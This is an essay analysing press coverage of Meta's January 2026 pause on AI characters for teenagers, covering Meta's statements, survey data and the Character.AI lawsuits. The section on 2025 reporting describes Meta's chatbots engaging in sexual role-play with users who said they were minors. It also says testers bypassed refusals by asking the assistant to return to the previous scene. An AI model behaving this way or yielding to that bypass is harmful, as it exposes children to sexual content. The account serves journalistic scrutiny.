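# How the press received Meta's January 2026 pause on AI characters for teenagers

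## What Meta's AI characters were and why teenagers' use of them was disputed

On Friday 23 January 2026 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. An AI character is a chatbot with its own name and personality, which people message much as they would a friend. Most news outlets reported the announcement simply as a pause. A few called it a retreat or an admission of defeat, and some suspected that Meta chose a Friday so that fewer people would notice. By then journalists had been reporting for much of a year on sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and users who appeared to be children, and a smaller competitor had already barred teenagers from a similar product.

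### The characters and the assistant

Meta launched its AI characters in September 2023, on the same day as the Meta AI assistant, a separate product. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) describes both. The assistant was a general-purpose chatbot that answered questions, drew on Microsoft's Bing for current information, generated images and could help a group of friends choose a hiking trail. The 28 characters were meant for company and amusement. Each had a backstory, and celebrities played some of them. Snoop Dogg was a dungeon master, Tom Brady was a sports debater called Bru, and Kendall Jenner was a "ride-or-die companion" called Billie. Most of the characters had little information about events after 2022, a much smaller flaw in a make-believe friend than in an assistant. People in the United States could message them on WhatsApp, Messenger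 and Instagram.

Meta withdrew the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, after less than a year, and turned to characters made by its users. Meta (2024) announced a tool for making them, AI Studio, on 29 July. Anyone in the US could open it on the web or in the Instagram app, start from a template or from scratch, and choose a name, personality, tone, picture and tagline. Users could keep a character private, share it with friends and followers, or let anyone find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Instagram creators could also build an AI version of themselves to answer messages from fans.

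A few profiles that Meta had created and run itself, without celebrities, stayed online until January 2025, when users came across them. Many objected to computer-generated people with invented lives, and Meta deleted the profiles within days. The user-made characters remained, and Meta did not close AI Studio to new characters or edits until 10 August 2026. It kept the existing characters running after that date.

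### What reporters found in 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), published in April, drew on internal documents, people who had worked on the chatbots, and the newspaper's own tests. Over several months from January, its reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots, some through Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Both the Meta AI assistant and many user-made characters engaged in sexual role-play with users who had given an age under 18. Some of the characters portrayed minors. The assistant often refused at first or steered towards something innocent, but the testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

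Meta had paid for the right to use the voices of several actors, including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, after assuring them that it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations. In one test, the chatbot used Cena's voice for a sexual scenario with a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. The voices were part of the Meta AI assistant and were unrelated to the celebrity cast of 2023. Meta did not class the assistant as an AI character, so the January 2026 pause on characters left it available to teenagers.

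Former and current staff also told the newspaper that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained in 2023 that the chatbot team was too cautious. They said Meta then loosened its rules, making an exception for romantic role-play in its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that minors would be exposed to explicit content. Late in 2024, after long internal lobbying, Zuckerberg agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

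Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, and its spokesman described the use they depicted as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection has some merit, because reporters who push a chatbot towards a bad answer learn what it can do but not how often a real 14-year-old gets that answer. However, the spokesman also spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products", which conflicts with an internal note in which a Meta employee wrote that the assistant would break its rules "within a few prompts" even when the user claimed to be 13.

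Meta nevertheless made a separate version of the assistant that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers, and it restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices. In the last days before publication, the reporters tested the assistant again, and it still often went along with sexual scenarios when users merely said they were underage.

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters obtained Meta's rules for its chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reproduces the Reuters story. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and told Meta's staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe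 a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone conceded that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently, and the company declined to provide the revised text. The standards, by their own terms, did not describe "ideal or even preferable" output, and they do not show what any child actually read. But they weaken Meta's reply to the April tests. Behaviour that the spokesman had called hypothetical was at least partly allowed by rules that several departments had approved, and it is hard to see how so many reviewers could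 have approved the examples by mistake.

Two weeks later, on Friday 29 August, Stone announced new safeguards in an email to Reuters. Singh (2025) reported in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report* that Meta would train its systems to avoid flirtatious conversations with minors and to avoid discussing self-harm or suicide with them. Meta would also limit minors' access to certain AI characters. Stone described these steps as temporary while the company worked on longer-term measures. By then, US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. The January 2026 pause therefore extended a restriction that was nearly five months old and that Meta had called temporary from the beginning.

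### How Meta decides who is a teenager

These limits apply only to accounts that Meta treats as belonging to minors. Meta does this mainly through the Teen Account, which Instagram introduced in September 2024 and Meta later extended to Facebook and Messenger. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets one automatically. It is private by default, restricts messages from strangers and filters sensitive material more strictly. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

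A teenager can avoid the restrictions on teenage accounts by entering a false year of birth. To address this, Meta uses age prediction software, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor regardless of the birthday given. It uses clues such as a friend's message wishing the user a happy sixteenth birthday. If the software classifies a supposed adult as a probable teenager, Meta can move the account into the teenage settings. Because these clues are indirect, the software will miss some teenagers and misclassify some adults. The April tests show why identifying teenagers registered as adults matters, since Meta's first fix applied to accounts registered to minors and did much less for users who only mentioned being underage in the chat.

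### How many teenagers used such chatbots

The most widely repeated figure came from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. It appears in the headline of Ortutay (2025), *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, which reported Meta's October promise of parental controls. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) presents the survey behind the figure. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling and 341 from a commercial panel that is not randomly sampled.

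The respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "like digital friends or characters" that one can text or talk with at any time, in conversations meant to "feel personal and meaningful". Character.AI and Replika were given as examples. ChatGPT or Claude might also count if someone used them as companions, but homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions did not. The respondents were then asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" 72% reported having done so at least once, 52% at least a few times a month and 13% daily.

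Asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% of all the teenagers surveyed chose "as a tool or program", while 12% mentioned emotional or mental health support and 8% romantic or flirtatious interactions. Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with real friends than with companions. But 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done, and 33% had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the survey, also took a side by supporting legislation to ban such products for minors.

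The 72% figure is probably too high. That autumn, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers of the same ages, drawn from a panel recruited mainly by random sampling. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of them used any AI chatbot. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so they should have fewer users than chatbots overall, and sampling error alone would not explain a gap of eight percentage points. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the Common Sense report, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, but that "it's likely still a lot of kids using" them. The report also lists this possible confusion among its limitations.

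The two surveys agree more closely on narrower questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which used the same Pew data, reported that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The 12% figure matches the one in the Common Sense survey, although the wording was not identical. A later Common Sense Media study, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. But it counted only children who used AI, included children as young as nine and asked a broader question, so it cannot show that the habit has grown.

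None of these figures measures the use of Meta's AI characters. Pew asked about six chatbots by name and found that 20% of teenagers used Meta AI and 9% Character.ai, but it did not ask about Meta's characters separately. The definition in the Common Sense survey named no Meta product. The closest thing to an estimate is a remark in The Wall Street Journal that chatbots were "not yet hugely popular" among Meta's three billion users. The 72% figure cited in stories about Meta is a loose measure of the whole market, and nobody outside the company knows how many teenagers lost access to characters they used in January 2026.

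### The precedent of Character.AI

Reporters compared Meta with Character.AI, a Californian startup whose main product, open-ended conversation with characters made by users, was a side feature at Meta. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become emotionally attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued the company.

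A year later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Before that date, it would cap their chats at two hours a day and then lower the cap. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams, and a new system would check users' ages. According to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, the restriction took effect on 25 November as planned.

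The lawsuits moved towards settlement on 7 January 2026, sixteen days before Meta's announcement. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) described court filings in cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, in which the parties reported a "mediated settlement in principle". Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, counted Garcia's case and four others. The defendants in Garcia's suit were Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both founders. The agreements were not yet final. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case.

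Not long before Meta's pause, Character.AI had withdrawn its central product from teenagers and offered them other things to do with its characters. The similar timing and subject made it easy to describe both companies as backing away from AI companions for teenagers. But Meta withdrew only one of its many features, kept its assistant available to the same users, and told them that the characters would return.

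## What Meta wrote and what it told reporters

Meta announced the pause in about 190 words added to a blog post from the previous October. It described the change as a step towards a better product and did not mention the sexual conversations that reporters had uncovered in 2025. The company gave journalists two more reasons, saving engineering work and the wishes of parents. The three reasons can all be true, but they do not fully explain why teenagers had to lose the characters before a replacement existed.

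### The promise of October 2025

The older post, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), appeared on 17 October 2025 under the names of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. It promised three controls. Parents would be able to switch off all of a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block individual characters, and receive "insights" into the topics their teenagers discussed with the characters and with the Meta AI assistant. Ortutay pointed out that parents would not see the full chats and could not turn off the assistant.

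Mosseri and Wang wrote that Meta was still building these controls and that families would start to see them "early next year". The controls would come first to Instagram, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They gave no date for other countries.

Mosseri and Wang also listed Meta's existing protections. Teenagers could reach only a limited group of characters, which kept to topics such as education, sports and hobbies and avoided romance. Meta had designed the characters not to encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. Parents could see whether a teenager was chatting with characters, though not what about, and could limit total time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. By their account, the characters were already suitable for teenagers, and the new controls would only give parents more oversight.

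### The update of January 2026

Meta began the January update by recalling this promise. It wrote that since October it had started building "a new version of AI characters", which would give people "an even better experience". The word "even" implies that the existing experience was good, and Meta named no fault in it. Meta said it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally" while it worked on the new version.

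In October, Meta had planned to introduce the parental controls in four countries and on one app. It now withdrew the characters "globally", from teenagers in every country and on all its apps. Teenagers in Brazil, where Meta had set no date for the controls, would lose the characters just as Canadian teenagers would.

Meta announced the pause on 23 January but gave no start or end date. Teenagers would lose access "starting in the coming weeks", so they could keep using the characters for a while after the announcement. The characters would stay closed to them "until the updated experience is ready", and only Meta could decide when that was.

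Meta applied the pause to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and to self-declared adults whom it suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction software. Meta already used this software, but a misclassified adult would now lose the characters entirely instead of getting a more restricted selection. The update did not explain how to correct such an error. But using the software also extended the pause to teenagers registered as adults, whom Meta's first fix in 2025 had largely missed.

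In the next sentence of the update, Meta wrote that when it did "deliver on our promise" of more oversight, the controls would apply to "the latest version of AI characters". The off switch and the blocking of individual characters therefore depended on a product without a release date. Meta had effectively dropped "early next year" for both controls, though it did not say so. In the meantime, every teenager would be treated as if a parent had used the off switch. This was stricter than anything Meta had promised in October, and parents who were content with the characters had no say.

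Finally, Meta exempted the assistant. Teenagers could still use it for "helpful information and educational opportunities", a phrase Meta had also used in October, with "default, age-appropriate protections in place". Meta did not explain why it kept the assistant available while pausing the characters. The two products served different purposes, but the Wall Street Journal's testers had drawn both into sexual role-play, so Meta needed to justify the exemption.

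Meta added that it was still working on insights into conversations with the assistant. This wording evidently caused some confusion, since Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a repost of The Verge's report, includes a same-day correction on this point. Meta's spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that the feature was "coming soon". *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a version of it for the separate Meta AI app in October 2026.

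### What Meta left out

The update does not mention a safety failure, a lawsuit or a government inquiry, although Meta faced all three. Reuters had published Meta's chatbot rules in August, families were suing social media companies over harm to teenagers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had opened an inquiry in September into how chatbots affect minors. ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* listed Meta among the six companies involved. The update never uses the word "safety". It comes closest to the subject when it mentions "protections" in the assistant, which Meta was not withdrawing.

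This silence is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem, because Mosseri and Wang had not mentioned Reuters or the regulator in October either. They had written only of "concerns parents have about this new technology". Meta usually left out bad news when it wrote about its AI products for teenagers.

Meta did respond to lawsuits elsewhere. Its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published on 16 January, accused plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting internal documents selectively to suggest that its platforms had harmed teenagers. To defend its record, Meta listed steps it had taken for families, including its October announcement of controls that would let parents see how their teenagers interacted with AI. It did not mention a pause, though the update followed seven days later. Meta may not yet have decided on one, or it may have decided and held back the news.

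The page's layout also made the change easy for a hurried reader to miss. A short summary of the whole post sits above the update, and in it Meta advertised "simple, new ways for parents to turn off" chats with AI characters. Parents did not yet have that control, and their teenagers were about to lose access to the characters anyway. The summary does not mention the pause, and Meta did not add it when it revised the page again in April 2026.

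The January update appears under Mosseri and Wang's names because Meta added it to their October post. Meta did not sign the update separately, so the byline is not evidence that either executive wrote any of it, though they may well have approved it.

### How the page changed afterwards

Meta revised the post again on 16 April 2026, for a reason unrelated to the pause. In October the company had compared its settings for teenagers to PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large Hollywood studios, owns the rating and objected to the comparison. According to Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*, the MPA argued that its guidelines did not match Meta's description of its own system and that the link could damage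 the MPA's public image.

The MPA (2026) announced an agreement with Meta. Meta would use the PG-13 mark far less when describing its accounts for teenagers, and it would add a disclaimer saying that the MPA neither rated content on Instagram nor endorsed Meta's settings. The terms took effect on 15 April. The next day Meta added the disclaimer to Mosseri and Wang's post and, half an hour later, to its January reply to the lawsuits.

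Meta had already rewritten another post, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), which first appeared on 14 October 2025, three days before the post about AI characters. It changed the text and headline in December and again on 31 March, and announced both changes at the top of the page. Meta was therefore willing to change even a headline when film studios complained about it, but it made no comparable correction to the summary that still listed an off switch for parents.

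Press quotations from October 2025 show some of the changes to Mosseri and Wang's post. ETCentric quoted Meta as saying it had designed its AI products "to give teens responses guided by PG-13 movie ratings". The same passage now describes responses "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+ and parent feedback". The new wording no longer names the PG-13 rating, and "inspired by" commits Meta to less than "guided by".

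A second passage has also changed, but the change is harder to date. Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'* quoted Meta's rule that its AI products should avoid replies that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie". In the current post, Meta's "goal" is to avoid age-inappropriate responses that would feel out of place in "an age-appropriate movie". The new wording is nearly circular and no longer gives parents a standard they can look up. Meta may not have weakened a rule into a goal, though, because Mosseri and Wang may have used the word "goal" from the beginning. Quartz took its quotation from the announcement of 14 October, and the current text of that announcement still has no "goal" in the sentence.

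These edits make the page an unreliable record of what Meta told parents in October about the content of its chatbots' replies. The page is labeled "Originally published on October 17, 2025", but its text differs from the original. Meta disclosed that it had updated the article but did not mark the altered passages. The parts about the pause are more reliable. Social Media Today quoted the first three of the update's four paragraphs in its report on the pause, and the wording of those paragraphs has not changed since. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns* (2025) also gave the timetable, countries and controls that the October text contains today.

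### The reasons Meta gave reporters

Vogel's statement to The Verge, which Ammon News carried in full, was more specific than the update. She said that after announcing the parental controls in October, Meta had begun work on a new generation of AI characters for adults and teenagers. It did not want to build the controls twice, once for the current characters and again for the new ones, so it would pause teenagers' access to the current ones. The new characters would "come with parental controls" when they became available to teenagers. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that a Meta spokesperson had also told the site that the controls would be part of the new version.

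Meta gave TechCrunch, a technology news site, a different emphasis. In a sentence that The Verge quoted, TechCrunch reported that Meta had made the changes because it had heard from parents who wanted more insight into their teenagers' conversations with AI characters and more control over them. In *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, Diallo (2026) summarised the rest of TechCrunch's report for Bloomberg, writing that Meta was not abandoning its efforts but wanted to develop a special version of an AI character for teenagers. The new characters would give age-appropriate answers and stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies.

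Vogel did not quite describe a special version for teenagers. The two accounts are compatible if Meta was rebuilding the characters for everyone and planned a restricted edition for younger users, which would be a natural approach. The list of topics is harder to explain because, according to Mosseri and Wang, Meta had already limited teenagers' characters to education, sports and hobbies in October. The new version therefore offered nothing new in this respect unless the October restriction had failed, which would have given Meta a safety reason for the pause that it chose not to disclose. A spokesperson may also have simply repeated the existing policy to a reporter. The surviving accounts of the conversation do not show which explanation is correct.

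Parents' wishes explain the controls better than they explain the pause. Parents who asked for more control would presumably have welcomed the off switch, which would have let each family decide, whereas the pause decided for them. The pause did help parents who were uneasy about conversations they could not see, because it stopped those conversations until Meta could offer some insight into them. But anyone who defends the pause on those grounds accepts that unsupervised chats with the characters were a problem in themselves, which Meta did not say in October or in January.

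Vogel's argument about double work is the most concrete of the three. It plausibly explains why Meta did not want to finish the controls for the existing characters, but not why it cut off teenagers' access. Software teams often avoid adding features to a product they are about to replace. But Meta could have saved the same work by leaving the characters available to teenagers, under the existing protections, until the new version arrived. Teenagers had been using them on those terms for months, and Meta had publicly described the terms as adequate.

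Other details of the pause fit the argument poorly. Adults kept the old characters while Meta worked on the new ones, so the rebuilding alone did not require anyone to lose access. Meta had set no date for the controls outside the four English-speaking countries, and a pause there would save no imminent work. The off switch also seems the easiest of the three controls to build twice. To carry out the pause, Meta had to block the characters for some accounts and not others, and a parent's switch would need much the same ability plus a new setting. Blocking individual characters and summarising topics were probably harder to build. Only Meta's engineers know how much work each control would take, and Vogel gave no figures.

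The deadline Meta set in October may supply part of the missing step. Meta had told parents to expect the controls early in 2026. If it delayed them until the new characters were ready and left the old characters running, teenagers would keep using those without the promised oversight for an unknown length of time. Closing the characters to teenagers avoided that embarrassment, at least in the four countries where the promise had a date. This reading requires no hidden scandal and makes Vogel's statement reasonably coherent. But it assumes that by January 2026 Meta thought teenagers were better off with no AI characters than with the existing ones without parental controls. Meta never explained that judgement, and until then it had let teenagers use the characters without those controls.

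## How news outlets described the pause

Most journalists who covered the pause repeated Meta's description of it and added some background on the company's troubles over child safety. A few interpreted it. Futurism, a science and technology site, published Landymore's *Meta Just Quietly Admitted a Major Defeat on AI* under the label "White Flag". Mashable called the pause "clearly an admission" and its announcement an extreme Friday news dump. A Friday news dump is the release of unwelcome news late in the week, when companies expect fewer people to notice. These descriptions contain several claims, some much better supported than others.

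### Thirteen reports compared

The news agencies gave the plainest accounts. Babu's Reuters story, *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally*, reported that Meta would suspend access while it built a new version for teenagers. It also briefly mentioned regulators' interest and Reuters' earlier story about Meta's chatbot rules. AJC, the website of an Atlanta newspaper, ran a similarly brief Associated Press (AP) story, which noted that Meta was due to stand trial the following week. Diallo summarized TechCrunch's report in two points for Bloomberg.

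Other outlets gave the pause more context. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* and The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* mentioned the earlier scandal over the chatbots. MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* opened with an upcoming trial in New Mexico, and Data Phoenix's *Meta cuts off teens access to AI characters amid safety concerns* mentioned the same trial in its second sentence. In *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, Oreskovic (2026) made the pause the top item of Fortune's technology newsletter on 26 January. YPulse, a firm that studies young consumers, published a news item, *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026), two days later.

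The table compares these ten reports with those of The Verge, Engadget and Social Media Today. The verbs come from the headlines, except for AP and Social Media Today, where they come from the opening sentence. The last column leaves out the reasons Meta gave.

| Report | Verb | Update to an older post? | Trial named | Motive the outlet suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJC, from AP | "halting" | No, only "a blog post" | Los Angeles | None |
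| Babu, Reuters | "halts" | "Updated blog post", no date | None | None |
| Diallo, Bloomberg | "pauses" | No | None | None |
| Ammon News, from The Verge | "is stopping" | Yes, from October | None | None |
| Engadget | "temporarily pulling" | No | New Mexico | None |
| Oreskovic, Fortune | "abruptly halts" | Yes, from October | New Mexico | None |
| MediaPost | "pauses" | No | New Mexico | None |
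| Fox Business | "to suspend" | "Updated blog post", no date | None | Safety, by implication |
| The Decoder | "shuts down" | No | None | Earlier reports about chats, by implication |
| Data Phoenix | "cuts off" | "Updated blog post", no date | New Mexico | Safety, by implication |
| Landymore, Futurism | "admitted" | "Updated blog post", no date | None | Hesitation about young users; scrutiny |
| Social Media Today | "is banning" | No | None | New concerns; the federal inquiry |
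| YPulse | "is suspending" | No | New Mexico | Safety; the coming trial |

These thirteen reports were hand-picked, so they cannot show what share of the press criticised Meta, how many people read each story or what readers concluded. All are in English, and many come from specialist technology or marketing sites. They are also not independent, since Diallo, Oreskovic, YPulse and The Verge all drew on TechCrunch. A republished story may carry a different headline from the original.

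The verb an outlet used for the pause did not reliably show how critical its report was. The Decoder used "shuts down", which sounds final, but its report was neutral and explained that access would end only "until a revised version is ready". YPulse used the milder "suspending" but questioned Meta's timing. All thirteen outlets mentioned in their text that Meta presented the change as temporary.

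Of the thirteen outlets in the table, only The Verge and Fortune reported that Meta had announced the pause by adding the news to a post from October. Storyboard18's *No more AI friends as Meta blocks teen access to AI characters*, an Indian report outside the table, also mentioned this. The placement is the best evidence for calling the pause quiet, yet Futurism put "quietly" in its headline and did not mention that the updated post was three months old.

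Six of the thirteen reports named a trial, but none named both of the trials that Meta faced. AP named the one in Los Angeles, over harm to children from Meta's apps, and the other five, including Engadget, named the one in New Mexico. Most of these outlets wrote only that the pause came shortly before a trial, but YPulse wrote that the timing "isn't coincidental".

Several outlets also wrote that Meta's changes were meant to improve safety, a purpose Meta's update did not state. The update promised only a "better" experience. Data Phoenix wrote that Meta was developing a "safer experience", Fox Business called the work a "safety overhaul", and YPulse wrote that the suspension of the characters would last until Meta "figures out how to make them safer". This wording makes Meta look more responsible than its own update did, but it also implies that the existing characters were unsafe.

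### Errors and corrections

The most important mistake in the coverage was about the parental controls, which Meta had announced in October but had not released when it paused the characters. In the first version of its report, Engadget said that Meta had "added chatbot-focused parental controls" and would shut teenagers out "regardless of their parental control settings". A blog copied that version and still displays it.

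Engadget corrected its report at 11:18 a.m. Pacific time on 23 January, a little over two hours after the timestamp on Meta's update. Engadget now writes that Meta "had said it was working on" the controls, and it has removed the phrase about existing settings. The Verge corrected a different point in its own report the same day.

Other outlets also wrongly reported that the parental controls were already available. Social Media Today wrote that Meta had "rolled out some new options" for parents in October, and Data Phoenix wrote that it had "launched parental controls". Reuters and Fox Business correctly reported that Meta had not yet launched them. The summary at the top of Mosseri and Wang's post probably contributed to the confusion, because it described the off switch as if it already existed.

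This error changes the apparent reason for the pause. No parent had used the controls, so Meta could not have learned from families' experience that they failed. A delay in releasing the controls would explain the pause at least as well as a new discovery of harm. If parents had been using the controls since October, Meta would seem to have tried supervision, found it inadequate and resorted to a ban. Social Media Today gave almost that account, describing the controls as working, reporting that Meta had "now decided" to cut off access, and inferring that "more concerns have been raised".

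Landymore knew that parents did not have the controls, but made other mistakes. He wrote that Meta was now developing the safety tools "from scratch", but its spokesperson had said only that the company did not want to build them twice. He also referred to sexual conversations by "chatbots based on celebrities including John Cena". In the Wall Street Journal's test, the chatbot with Cena's licensed voice was the Meta AI assistant, which teenagers could still use during the pause. Landymore's readers could have thought that Meta was withdrawing the product the Journal had tested.

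Some outlets also made smaller errors about the background. Fox Business credited the finding about "romantic or sensual" conversations to a September report on Instagram's safety features. The phrase came from Meta's internal standards, which described what a chatbot was allowed to do, not conversations that had taken place. YPulse described the New Mexico case as one about social media addiction and may have confused it with the Los Angeles case. Oreskovic and MediaPost described the New Mexico allegations as concerning the sexual exploitation of children.

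MediaPost attributed the new characters' planned topics, such as education and sports, to Meta's announcement, but the January update does not mention them. The press learned of them through TechCrunch. Data Phoenix dated Meta's use of film ratings as a guide for teenagers' chatbots to January, but Meta had announced it in October. These errors change little about the pause itself, but they show how a short rewrite can confuse what Meta published, what it told a reporter and when.

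### Four different claims

The critical reports combine four claims about the pause. The pause was quiet if Meta gave it little publicity. It was buried if Meta chose the time or place of the announcement so that people would miss it. It was a retreat if Meta withdrew the characters under pressure, and an admission if Meta conceded that they were unsafe for teenagers. Any of these can be true without the others; for example, a company can publicize a retreat or bury news that concedes nothing.

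Futurism and Fortune called the pause quiet. Oreskovic supported this better, writing that Meta "disclosed quietly on Friday in an update to an October blog post". Meta did give the news little prominence on its own site, but it was more open with reporters. Its spokesperson Vogel explained the decision to The Verge, and Meta also spoke to Engadget and TechCrunch.

Bloomberg published Diallo's brief at 5:14 p.m. UTC, fourteen minutes after the time on Meta's update. TechCrunch had already published a report that included Meta's explanation, so Meta had probably spoken to TechCrunch before posting the update, though it is unclear who approached whom. The early publication of its explanation suggests that Meta was not hoping to avoid all coverage, so "quiet" fairly describes how it published the pause on its website but not how it dealt with the press.

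Mashable called the announcement a news dump, which implies that Meta wanted it to escape notice. Oreskovic mentioned the Friday timing and the old post but did not suggest that Meta chose either for that reason. YPulse's remark about timing was a different accusation, about the New Mexico trial. A company that wanted to look responsible before a trial would normally want people to hear about its safety measures. Meta could have wanted both a safety measure to cite in court and little public attention, but that theory is more complicated than either accusation and would need its own evidence.

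Futurism used the strongest language of retreat, including the label "White Flag" and the word "defeat". Landymore also wrote that Meta was not the only chatbot company to "buckle under scrutiny". Social Media Today guessed, reasonably, that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry "would be playing on the minds of Meta execs". According to Engadget, Meta also faced an investigation by the Texas attorney general. The pause and the pressure are both certain, but none of these reports offered evidence that the pressure caused the pause.

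"Defeat" goes further than "retreat" because it suggests that Meta had given up. Diallo's brief had already reported the company's position that it was "not abandoning its efforts". Reporters did not have to believe this, but they had no evidence against it when they wrote.

### Stronger headlines than stories

Futurism's headline made a stronger claim than its article. According to the headline, Meta had "Quietly Admitted a Major Defeat on AI". In the second paragraph, Landymore wrote that the change signalled "at least some degree of hesitation at the company" over how young users engaged with its chatbots, which implies neither a defeat nor an admission. Landymore quoted no statement in which Meta conceded a fault, and the photo caption described the cut-off as "if only for the time being". Editors often write the headlines for reporters' stories, which may explain the difference.

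The words "on AI" are also too broad, because Meta withdrew only its AI characters, and only from teenagers. Landymore did not mention that teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant. Reuters and Bloomberg also left this out, but their omission was less misleading because they had not described the pause as a defeat for Meta's AI in general.

Landymore also overstated the Character.AI precedent. He wrote that the startup had "banned minors from the platform" in October 2025, but it had announced only that it would end their open-ended chats.

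Fortune's report was more restrained. The newsletter's headline used the word "abruptly", but in the item itself Oreskovic wrote that the change would happen "over the coming weeks". The announcement was abrupt in that Meta had promised parents a switch to turn the characters off in October, without hinting that it would remove them altogether, but the loss of access was not meant to be sudden. Oreskovic did not claim to know why Meta had acted, but he mentioned the New Mexico trial and the wider concern about AI and mental health as context. He also noted that Meta had given no date for the new characters.

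Mashable's "clearly an admission" is the boldest of the three judgements. The word "clearly" is justified only if evidence rules out Meta's own explanations, including the plausible ones.

### Whether the pause was an admission

In its January update, Meta admitted that its parental controls were not ready, but it did not acknowledge any fault in the characters or say that they were unsafe. It used the phrase "when we deliver on our promise", which implies that it had yet to deliver the controls. Babu also reported that Meta said on Friday that it had not launched them.

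Calling the pause an admission means treating Meta's conduct as a concession, and there is a serious argument for doing so. A company facing regulators and a trial has strong reasons never to write that its product harmed children, so if only explicit statements counted, nothing it did could be an admission. An action can also be better evidence of what a company thinks than a statement, because it requires giving something up. Meta gave up teenagers' use of the characters worldwide, for an unknown period, only three months after describing the existing protections as suitable. Its stated reasons do not fully account for that sacrifice, so it is natural to conclude that Meta had come to think less of the characters than it said in public.

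American courts have long dealt with this kind of inference. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. One of the two grounds given in the advisory committee's notes is that such a measure "is not in fact an admission", because it is equally consistent with an accident or with carelessness by the injured person. The committee cited Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that people must have been foolish before because they are wiser now.

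But the committee did not think this ground was enough, because the inference that a later repair shows an earlier fault "is still a possible one". The other ground, which it found "more impressive", was that courts should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them. A defendant might put off a repair that could be used against it in court.

Reporters do not have to follow a rule of evidence, so they may discuss an inference that a jury would not hear. The committee's reasoning still partly applies to them. The committee treats fault as a possible inference from a safety measure, whereas Mashable treated it as a clear one. The concern about discouraging safety measures also applies to some extent outside the courtroom. If the press reports every such measure as an admission of fault, companies have a reason to delay them or to announce them as quietly as they can.

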